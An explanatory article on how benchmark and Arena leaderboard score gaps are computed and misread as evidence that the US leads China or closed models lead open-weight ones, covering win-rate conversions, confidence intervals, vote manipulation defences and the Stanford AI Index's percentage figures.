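# Benchmark and leaderboard score gaps as evidence of who leads in AI

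## What it means to say that a score shows who leads

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by their scores on one or more tests. Companies, governments and journalists often treat a difference between two scores as evidence that one company or country leads another in AI. These comparisons mostly involve large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. The usual reference point is the frontier, which is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date, on a stated measure.

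In spring 2026 three organisations published estimates of how far China trailed the United States, or how far open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) trailed closed ones. The estimates differ, but all three can be right because they measure different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on a score based on people's votes on pairs of answers. The research group Epoch AI used an index of many benchmarks and put open-weight models about four months behind. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier.

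### Four choices in a claim of leadership

Anyone who says that X leads Y has chosen whom to compare, in what ability, in what unit and at what date.

| Source | Who | Ability | Unit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Best US model and best Chinese model | Winning people's votes in a chat | Per cent of a rating | March 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model and best closed models | Many benchmarks in one index | Months | Average, January to May 2026 |
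| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | Cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics | Months | April 2026 |

The choice of whom to compare can change the size of a gap. Stanford HAI took its figures from Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers. In March 2026 the gap was 8 points between the two leading companies (Anthropic and xAI), 39 points between the United States and China, and 49 points between closed and open-weight models. Each figure compares just two models, so a country with one excellent model looks as strong as a country with ten.

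A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives people access only through its own service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same distinction. Open source is a stricter term. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) defines it as requiring the developer to release the training data and code along with the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

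The gap between open-weight and closed models can differ from the gap between China and the United States, though people sometimes quote the first as if it were the second. They do so because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the frontier American ones are closed, and Epoch AI found the two gaps to be very similar. But on Arena in March 2026, the best Chinese model scored above the best open-weight model, so it must have been closed. And in December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

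The ability being tested matters just as much. AISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, on two kinds of cybersecurity work. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and it warns against extending either result to abilities outside cybersecurity.

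A leaderboard that covers several abilities has to combine them somehow, and the method of combining can decide who comes first. Suppose that two companies have these scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Coding | Mathematics | Science | Law | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 74 |
| Company B | 60 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 69.6 |

Company A ranks first on the average because its 30-point lead in coding outweighs Company B's 2-point leads in the other four abilities. If the leaderboard left out coding, B would rank first by 72 to 70. CAISI's results include a somewhat similar real case. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of nine benchmarks, but by 5 percentage points at most. It lost by 14 points in cybersecurity and 17 in abstract reasoning. Three of its four wins were in mathematics, which counted as one field out of five. Overall,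 it scored 800 on CAISI's scale, while Opus 4.6 scored 999.

Mozilla's report describes the distance between open and closed models in several units. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of chosen benchmarks, were closed and the next four were open, so the best open model was in fifth place. It was three points behind the leader on that index and five points behind on Epoch AI's. Mozilla estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, using data on how long a task models can complete. "Fifth place" and "three points" give rather different impressions. A rank doesn't measure distance, so the model in second place may be slightly or far behind the leader. On a site like Arena, one can also use a win rate, the share of votes that one model's answers win against another's.

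The date of a comparison matters because the gap jumps whenever either side releases a model. Epoch AI used one index to track the American and Chinese frontiers daily from 2023 to the end of 2025. The Chinese lag averaged seven months but ranged from four to 14 months depending on the day, so someone could make it look larger or smaller by choosing the date.

### What a benchmark score consists of

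A benchmark score depends on the tasks, the scoring rule and the test settings. A task may be a multiple-choice question, a mathematics problem or a bug to fix in a large program. The scoring rule turns each response into a number, and the published score is usually the average over all tasks.

Benchmarks differ more in how they score models than a results table makes it seem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly representative set of benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, a model succeeds if its code passes automatic checks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, a second language model judges whether the answer is correct. HealthBench gives partial credit for medical advice, based on criteria that physicians wrote.

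Test settings are everything around the model in a test: the prompts, the tools it can use, the agent software that lets it work in steps, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort, and the token budget (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far larger budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points (±11.0). On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget increased scores by 11.9 points (±10.4). On SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget is already large, nearly doubling it added only 0.3 points.

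If one company tests its model on FrontierMath with 1 million tokens and a rival tests with 10 million, a 12-point gap between them could come entirely from the difference in token budgets. Smaller details can also affect scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how a length limit can cut off a response before the model reaches its answer, and how two programs for extracting the final answer can give different marks to identical text.

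Testing every model under the same settings is an imperfect remedy, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the second model's low score is then weak evidence of what it could do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government testing bodies, says testers should always mark all models in the same way, but whether they should also fix the prompts and other settings depends on their purpose. Identical settings suit a test of how models respond to a given prompt, while a test of what each model can do at its best may need different settings for each. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal token budgets, over a wide range of budgets, and publishing the whole curve of scores against budget. Few published comparisons include that much detail. In January 2026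 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute that houses CAISI, described consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge".

### Right answers and preferences

Most benchmarks score models against right answers, or at least a standard written in advance, but Arena uses visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, reads two anonymous answers and votes for the better one by whatever standard they like. A statistical procedure then calculates a rating for each model from the votes, much as chess federations rate players from their games, and only the differences between ratings are meaningful.

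Votes cover qualities that are hard to grade, such as tone, clarity and whether an answer addressed what the person wanted. But voters may well prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, particularly on subjects they do not know. And if both models can handle most requests, the votes will mostly reflect style. Two models can therefore be almost level on Arena and far apart on hard problems in mathematics or cybersecurity. This partly explains why a gap of 2.7% and a gap of eight months can both be accurate.

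### Percentage points, odds and chance

On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, CAISI measured 63% for Opus 4.6 and 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 4.6 therefore scored 17 percentage points higher, which is 37% more than DeepSeek V4 Pro's score. A writer who confuses percentage points with per cent can make a gap look more than twice as large as it is, or half as large.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Opus 4.6's odds of solving one of these puzzles were 63 to 37, or 1.70. That is twice the odds for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were 46 to 54, or 0.85.

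Odds are useful because a percentage point does not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 91% for Opus 4.6. The gap is only 5 percentage points, but the odds of a correct answer were 24 to 1 for GPT-5.5 and 10.1 to 1 for Opus 4.6. The ratio between them, about 2.4, is larger than the odds ratio for the 17-point gap on ARC-AGI-2. Whether points or odds describe a gap better depends on the use. Someone who has to clean up after every failure will notice a failure rate of 4% instead of 9%, but someone who counts finished tasks will hardly see a difference.

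Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount to the log-odds. In the ARC-AGI-2 example the log-odds were 0.53 and −0.16, and the difference of 0.69 is the logarithm of 2. CAISI's overall scale works this way, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a given task. If a model solves a task half the time, 200 more points raise its success rate to 75%, a gain of 25 percentage points. If it already solves a task 90% of the time, the same 200 points raise the rate to 96.4%, a gain of about 6 percentage points.

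Any score also contains some luck, because a benchmark has a limited number of tasks. A confidence interval is the range of values compatible with the measured score, given the number of tasks. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the standard deviation of its results is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.49. Dividing by the square root of the number of questions, which is 10, gives a standard error of 0.049. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, from about 50% to about 70%. With 400 questions and the same score, the interval would be half as wide.

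That calculation applies to how well the model would do on the wider population of questions like these. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes this from the model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, for which the simple formula gives an interval that is too wide. Two models can differ reliably on the benchmark's own questions without differing reliably on the wider population. A claim that a company "leads in science" is about the wider population, so it needs the wider interval.

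Even a narrow interval accounts only for chance, and a gap can mislead for other reasons. Saturation occurs when the best models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can raise its score above what it would achieve on unseen questions. Selective reporting means publishing favourable results and omitting unfavourable ones, whether they come from different benchmarks, model versions or settings.

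## Turning an Arena rating difference into a win rate

In March 2026, the best American model was rated 39 points higher than the best Chinese model on Arena, according to Stanford HAI. A gap of that size means voters would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. A short formula converts the rating gap into a win rate, but how to interpret that win rate depends on how Arena collects votes and fits ratings to them.

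### From votes to ratings

Arena (earlier called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) picks two models itself and shows their answers side by side as A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting with one of four buttons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists these as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes don't count towards the ranking.

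Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that visitors compare answers instead of marking them because a large crowd can't apply one marking scheme consistently, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Visitors also write their own prompts, so the questions are always fresh. By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9.2 million votes and 427 models for its text leaderboard alone.

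To get from votes to ratings, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each competitor a single number for strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, the chance that A wins a vote is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Solving the same formula for d gives d = 400 × log10(P / (1 − P)). If A and B were the only two models and A won 60 of 100 votes, A's odds would be 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the best-fitting ratings would be 70 points apart. With hundreds of models, no set of ratings reproduces every pair's record exactly, so Arena's software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

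This lets Arena compare models that have rarely been matched directly. If A is 39 points above B and B is 38 points above C, then A is 77 points above C. The method assumes that a model's strength is a single quantity. If voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the formula would be wrong for at least one pair, whatever the ratings.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena fixed one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and rated all the others relative to it.

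The base of 10 in the formula is easy to get wrong. Huang and colleagues write the model with the natural exponential e and then multiply by 400, which, read literally, would turn a 100-point gap into a 56% win rate. With base 10, the win rate is 64%, the figure the investor Tunguz (2026) also gives.

### What a difference is worth

| Rating difference | Win rate of the higher-rated model | Odds of winning a vote | Direct votes needed to rule out an even match |
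|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 1.03 | 18,500 |
| 22 | 53.2% | 1.14 | 960 |
| 39 | 55.6% | 1.25 | 300 |
| 77 | 60.9% | 1.56 | 80 |
| 174 | 73.1% | 2.72 | 15 |

The last column gives about how many votes between the two models it would take for the 95% confidence interval around the expected win rate to exclude 50%. A person using both models would not notice a 5-point gap, because the higher-rated one wins only 1.4 more votes per hundred than it loses. Near an even match, each rating point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the win rate.

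A win rate of 55.6% counts half of the ties as wins for A, so A wins fewer than 55.6% of votes outright. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena counts each decisive vote as two matches with the same result, and each tie as one win and one loss. When Arena left ties out of its text leaderboard in November 2026, the vote total of one leading Google model fell by 24%. If 24% of the votes between A and B are ties, a 39-point lead means that A wins about 44 votes in 100, loses 32 and ties 24.

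Leaving ties out makes gaps look larger. Google's top model was 39 points above the best model from the Chinese company Moonshot with ties counted and 49 points above without them, based on the same voters and answers. Two Arena gaps are directly comparable only if both treat ties the same way.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

People tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so a model can gain votes by writing more and adding headings. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced an adjustment called style control (LMSYS, 2024). It adds coefficients to the Bradley-Terry fit for differences in answer length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

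*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) defines the length feature as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore gives a value of 0.02 when the answers are 500 and 520 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 20 and 40 tokens long. The fit estimates how much this feature sways voters and bases the models' ratings only on what remains.

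The adjustment changed the ranking a good deal. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, fell below most frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than formatting. But Li and colleagues point out that their evidence is observational. Answers that explain their reasoning may be both longer and more often correct, so the adjustment could remove some of the rating a model gained by being correct.

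Style control is now the default for text, so the formula predicts how often A would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. A's actual share of the votes may be higher or lower. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model they had just been talking to, so Arena added a coefficient for each bias, as it does for style.

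### Which places are ties

LMArena's published ranking software, *Arena Rank*, calculates a 95% confidence interval for each rating from the votes. Chiang and colleagues chose a type of interval that remains valid when the Bradley-Terry model is only an approximation.

The margin depends mainly on the number of votes. For a model that wins about half of its votes, the formula implies a margin of roughly 680 points divided by the square root of the vote count. With 20,779 votes, that is 4.7 points, and Arena's published margin for a model with that many votes is 5. If the formula used e in place of 10, the margin would be about 11. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard, and the margin at that minimum would be about 22 points.

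Narrower rankings have far fewer votes. In December 2025 the leader of the French-language ranking in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 377 votes and a margin of error of 33 points, so its true rank could have been anywhere from first to 23rd.

Here is the top of the text leaderboard in mid-November 2026. The ratings, margins and vote counts come from an Arena table that lists developers and prices. The model names come from the 22 November ranking, matched to the entries in that table.

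| Place | Model | Developer | Rating | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3 to 10 |
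| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3 to 11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1,502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3 to 14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3 to 14 |

The last column is Arena's rank spread, the range from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above that model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of that model's interval. The ranking that Chiang and colleagues described in 2024 used only the best possible rank. This favored new models because they had few votes and therefore wide intervals, so few models were clearly ahead of them.

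Arena's *Ranking method* calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is too loose a test. Carbon and Opus 5.5 tie under this rule because both could be third, even though Carbon's rating interval starts at 1,516 and Opus 5.5's ends at 1,513.

A better test compares the rating difference with the margin of that difference, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Carbon and Argon are 4 points apart with a margin of √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, so they tie for first place. Carbon and Muse Wonder are 15 points apart with a margin of 12, so Carbon is probably ahead even though their intervals overlap slightly. Argon is also ahead of Muse Wonder, by 11 points with a margin of 8. Muse Wonder ties with Opus 5.5 and with Fable 5, though its difference from Fable 5 is barely within the margin. The five Anthropic models in places 4 to 8 all tie with one another.

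This test treats the errors in the two ratings as independent, which is only roughly true because the same fit produces both. It also assumes someone chose the pair before looking at the results. Anyone who searches 427 models for impressive gaps will find some due to luck, so borderline cases like Muse Wonder and Fable 5 deserve little weight.

By 22 November Carbon had 1,527 points and Argon 1,520. If the margins of error were similar to those in mid-November, the 7-point gap was still a tie. A third Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, had joined the leaderboard with 1,512 points, the same score as Muse Wonder.

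Uneven vote counts can also distort the ratings. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes research in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to frequent comparisons and more to rare ones, which makes the ratings fairer to models with few votes but widens the intervals.

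### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues found that deleting two votes from Arena's historical data, or 0.003% of the total, put a different model first. They couldn't try every combination of deletions, so they estimated how strongly each vote affects the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and fitted the ratings again. The second fit is exact, so the change of leader is certain. However, the search can miss fragile rankings, so passing this test doesn't prove that a ranking is robust.

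This weakens claims about first place much more than claims about large gaps. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose the most damaging votes, and they found that rankings are more fragile when the ratings are closer. When two models are almost level, the confidence intervals already show that either is about equally likely to be ahead. Two votes couldn't remove a 39-point gap between models with thousands of votes each. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written prompts, were notably more stable than Arena's. Using AI systems as judges made no consistent difference to stability.

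Deliberate manipulation takes more votes, but Min and others (2025), cited by Huang and colleagues, showed that a few hundred planted votes can change the top of the ranking. Huang and colleagues also cite a different Huang and others (2025), who found that attackers can recognise a model from its answers despite the anonymity, and then vote for or against it.

Planted votes shift the ratings of new models most, because those models have few votes. If a model had 4,273 votes, Carbon's total in mid-November, and won about half of them, 100 planted wins that Arena's filters missed would raise its rating by about 8 points. The same 100 wins would raise the rating of a model with 84,375 votes by less than half a point.

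Arena has several defences. It chooses which models to pair, so an attacker has to wait for the target model to appear. It discards conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its name, which removes just under 4% of votes. It also limits how often the same prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes. Since September 2025 it has excluded people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

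Chiang and colleagues described an early version of such a filter. It calculates how unusual each vote is compared with earlier votes on the same two models, then combines the results across each visitor's votes. That should catch people who vote at random or always against the majority. Someone who votes normally until the target model appears would be harder to detect, and the filter for revealed names doesn't help if the attacker can recognise the model by its style.

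### Different boards, different leaders

Arena runs separate leaderboards for different kinds of work, and a lead on one may not carry over to another. People judge written answers on the text leaderboard and model-built websites and applications on Code Arena's web development leaderboard.

In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 led Code Arena by 77 points, a win rate of 60.9%. On the text board in mid-November it was seventh, 24 points behind Carbon. Part of the difference between the two results comes from timing, since Arena added Argon to the text board only on 30 September. But Fable 5.1 was also a point below Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena had listed about seven months earlier, so text voters saw no improvement between the two Anthropic models.

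The subject of the prompts doesn't fully explain this. Arena (2026) also published a ranking for 22 November based only on answers to text prompts about software and IT. Fable 5.1, which had led when people judged finished websites, was not in the top 15 of this ranking, so it was at least 22 points behind the leader. OpenAI had no model in the overall top 15 but two in the software top 15, GPT-6.1 Sol in 11th place and GPT-6 Astra in 15th. Carbon led both lists, by 7 points overall and by 1 point in software.

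The win-rate formula doesn't apply to Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026 for models that carry out longer tasks with tools. Users there don't vote between two answers, so a 10-point lead doesn't mean a 51.4% win rate. The scores come largely from what happens during a session, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, expresses disapproval or has to correct the model. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), the overall index covered 10.9 million sessions by November 2026.

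These scores also depend on how Arena defines good behaviour. Until October 2026, it measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model that never failed got no credit. It now counts failures per command, and many models changed rank as a result.

### From preference to capability

A precise text rating can still be a poor guide to which model is more capable, partly because people mostly ask things that several models can answer well. When Arena introduced a ranking for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of all prompts qualified, so a large advantage on hard questions can produce only a small overall lead. If model A won 90% of votes on those prompts and half of the votes on everything else, its overall win rate would be 52.2% and its lead would be 15 points, which was the gap between first and third place in mid-November.

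Another reason is that voters can mistake a fluent wrong answer for a correct one. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between Arena's voters and expert raters, which is evidence that the votes are not arbitrary. But they collected their data by early 2024, and as models improve, the mistakes they still make are likely to be harder for a casual reader to spot.

Developers can also train a model to please voters. In April 2025 Arena said that a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on its site had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Style control adjusts for length and formatting, but not for flattery, humour or a confident tone.

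Arena argues that fixed tests have worse problems. Their questions can leak into training data, they rarely resemble the open-ended way people use chatbots, and many useful tasks have no single right answer. Arena's prompts are new and come from real users, and it publishes its ranking code and some of its votes so others can check the results. Arena says in its FAQ that good evaluation should reflect "lived experience, not just expert opinion". This is a strong argument if the question is which chatbot people will like. Blind votes by the public are about the most direct evidence a company could have when choosing a model for a general chat product.

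The argument is weaker when someone uses the ratings to say who leads in AI. CAISI and Arena have both rated DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead, with about three times the odds of solving a given task. On Arena's text board of 22 November, it was 38 or 45 points ahead, depending on its reasoning setting, for a win rate of 55% or 56%. When both models solve a problem, CAISI records two successes, while Arena's voters still choose the answer they like better.

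## Reading the gap figures in the Stanford AI Index

The 39-point figure comes from the AI Index, a yearly report on the state of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). News stories mostly repeated it as 2.7%, but only the figure in points is informative.

The AI Index chapter *Technical Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2026) takes its main gap figures from Arena's ratings in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464. The highest-rated open-weight model, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1,454, which was 49 points below Opus 4.6. The highest-rated models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another. In February 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points and trailed OpenAI's o1 by five.

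Stanford HAI got 2.7% by dividing the 39-point gap by the lower rating, 1,464. The chapter gives the gap between closed and open-weight models as 3.4% in one place and 3.3% in another. That 49-point gap is 3.4% of the lower rating, 1,454, and 3.3% of the higher one, 1,503, so the two figures probably come from different denominators.

### Why a percentage of a rating has no meaning

The zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change any predictions. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, call this property shift-invariance. Their example shifts the ratings by 40 points, which happens to be about the size of the gap between the United States and China.

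So someone has to choose where the scale starts. Arena's notebook code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, adds 1,000 to every model's fitted strength by default. With a default of zero, the code would produce ratings 1,000 points lower from the same votes. Here is what different choices would do to the gap between Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed:

| Change to every rating | Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed | Gap in points | Gap in per cent | Win rate of Opus 4.6 |
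|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 higher | 2,503 | 2,464 | 39 | 1.6% | 55.6% |
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| 1,000 lower | 503 | 464 | 39 | 8.4% | 55.6% |
| 1,400 lower | 103 | 64 | 39 | 61% | 55.6% |

Temperature scales have the same problem. A 20°C day is 100% warmer than a 10°C day in Celsius, but 36% warmer in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees.

Arena's software has used different starting points. The sample run published with LMArena's ranking code put Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1,124 points. On the scale in the AI Index, the best models already had about 1,400 points before that model came out. A 39-point gap below a leader with 1,124 points would be 3.6%.

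The same point gap also becomes a smaller percentage as newer models raise the top rating. In May 2023 the best closed model, GPT-4, led the best open-weight model, Vicuna-13B, by 174 points, which Stanford HAI reports as 15.2%. A 174-point lead for Opus 4.6 would be 13.1%, even though voters would prefer the leader just as often.

A single-digit percentage gap can mean anything from an even match to a fairly one-sided one. A model that trailed Opus 4.6 by 136 points would be less than 10% behind, yet Opus 4.6 would win about 69% of votes between them. Stanford HAI treats the single-digit gap between the two countries as a sign that they are close.

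The difference in odds is a meaningful percentage because it doesn't depend on where the scale starts. A 39-point lead made the American model's odds of winning a vote 25% better than even.

### The gaps as win rates, and how they changed

The win-rate formula from the previous section turns each gap into a share of votes, counting a tie as half a win:

| Comparison | Date | Gap in points | Percentage in the Index | Win rate of the leader |
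|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | May 2023 | Over 300 | | About 85% or more |
| US and China | February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 50.7% |
| US and China | March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| Closed and open-weight | May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73.1% |
| Closed and open-weight | August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51.0% |
| Closed and open-weight | March 2026 | 49 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 57.0% |
| First and fourth company | February 2025 | 97 | | 63.6% |
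| First and fourth company | March 2026 | 22 | | 53.2% |

In May 2023, GPT-4 scored above 1,300 points and the best Chinese model scored below 1,000, according to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article on the Index. The first Chinese model on Stanford HAI's chart is ChatGLM-6B, a small model with about six billion parameters, so part of the 2023 gap may reflect which Chinese models Arena had listed by then.

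Both the national gap and the open-weight gap almost vanished and then grew again. China was five points behind in February 2025 and 39 points behind in March 2026. Open-weight models were seven points behind in August 2024 and 49 points behind in March 2026. Stanford HAI describes these similar patterns in opposite ways, writing that the open-weight gap "reopened" but that the national gap has "effectively closed".

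The five-point figure is uncertain because the previous edition of the Index gave a different one for the same month. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) lists Google at 1,385 points, OpenAI at 1,366 and DeepSeek at 1,362. That puts the best Chinese model 23 points behind Google's, which corresponds to a win rate of 53.3% for Google's model, compared with 50.7% for a five-point gap.

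DeepSeek was four points behind OpenAI in the 2025 edition and five behind in the 2026 edition. The discrepancy comes from Google, which led OpenAI by 19 points in the 2025 edition but didn't have the top American model in the 2026 edition's figures for that month. Style control, Arena's adjustment for length and formatting, is a likely reason. The 2026 charts use ratings with style control, while the 2025 charts don't mention it. Such an adjustment could easily move a model by 19 points, since Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that the difference in length between two answers was worth about 41 points on average in Arena votes.

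The mismatch affects comparisons over time. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which uses the 2025 edition's data, gives a gap of 103 points in January 2024. That figure is consistent with the 23 points for February 2025, and between those dates the American win rate fell from 64% to 53%. Adding the 39 points for March 2026 to the same series would mix two versions of the ratings. The gap grew after February 2025 whichever starting figure is used, but by 16 points from the 23-point figure and by 34 from the other.

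The narrowing among the leading companies has this problem too. The 97-point spread between first and fourth place comes from the 2025 edition's ratings, and the 22-point spread comes from the 2026 edition's. The spread probably did shrink, but the adjustment could account for some of the 75-point change.

### The 2025 edition's percentages

In the 2025 edition, the main comparison between the two countries used four benchmarks with right answers. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) gives the American lead on each in percentage points:

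| Benchmark | Subject | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Questions that combine text and images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 31.6 | 3.7 |

The scale on these tests has a real zero, which means that a model got nothing right. A lead of 31.6 points on HumanEval means that the American model solved about 32 more problems in every hundred. The 2.7% in the 2026 edition doesn't count tasks, so it can't be compared with the earlier edition's gaps of 0.3 in general knowledge and 3.7 in programming. It doesn't show that the first gap grew or that the second shrank.

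Saturation can also hide a gap on tests like these. In an example from the 2026 chapter, two American models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, were about 1% apart on MMLU but 9% apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options per question. The 0.3-point gap on MMLU at the end of 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the best Chinese model knew as much as the best American one. The 8.1-point gap on MMMU is stronger evidence of an American lead.

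The same list of highlights in the 2025 edition also gave gaps as percentages of Arena ratings. In a year, the gap between the first and tenth models fell from 11.9% to 5.4%, and the gap between the first two fell from 4.9% to 0.7%. Google's top-ranked model had 1,385 points, so the 5.4% gap is about 71 points, which gives it a 60% win rate against the tenth model. The 0.7% gap is about 10 points, a 51% win rate against the second. Converting the older percentages would require the leader's rating at the time.

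The open-weight gap in that edition fell from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. The 1.70% figure is the same 23-point gap between Google and DeepSeek, because DeepSeek's model was both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model. By March 2026, the best Chinese model was Dola-Seed and the best open-weight model was GLM-5.

### How the press misread the figures

The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had collapsed to 2.7% from "17.5-31.6 percentage points in May 2023". The earlier figures are the gaps on MMLU and HumanEval in the 2025 edition of the Index. They date from the end of 2023, not May, and the range leaves out the smallest of the four gaps, 13.5 points on MMMU. More importantly, they are differences in the percentage of correct answers, while 2.7% is a percentage of a rating.

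The Arena charts in the 2026 edition begin in May 2023, which may be how that date became attached to the wrong numbers. Rogelberg's article gives the matching comparison for that month, a lead of more than 300 Arena points. By coincidence, that would be more than 30% of the Chinese model's rating, so the mistaken range looks plausible.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* gives the 2.7% lead in its opening summary without mentioning Arena or ratings. Anyone who reads only that summary would naturally make the mistake of assuming that the American model had done 2.7% better on some test.

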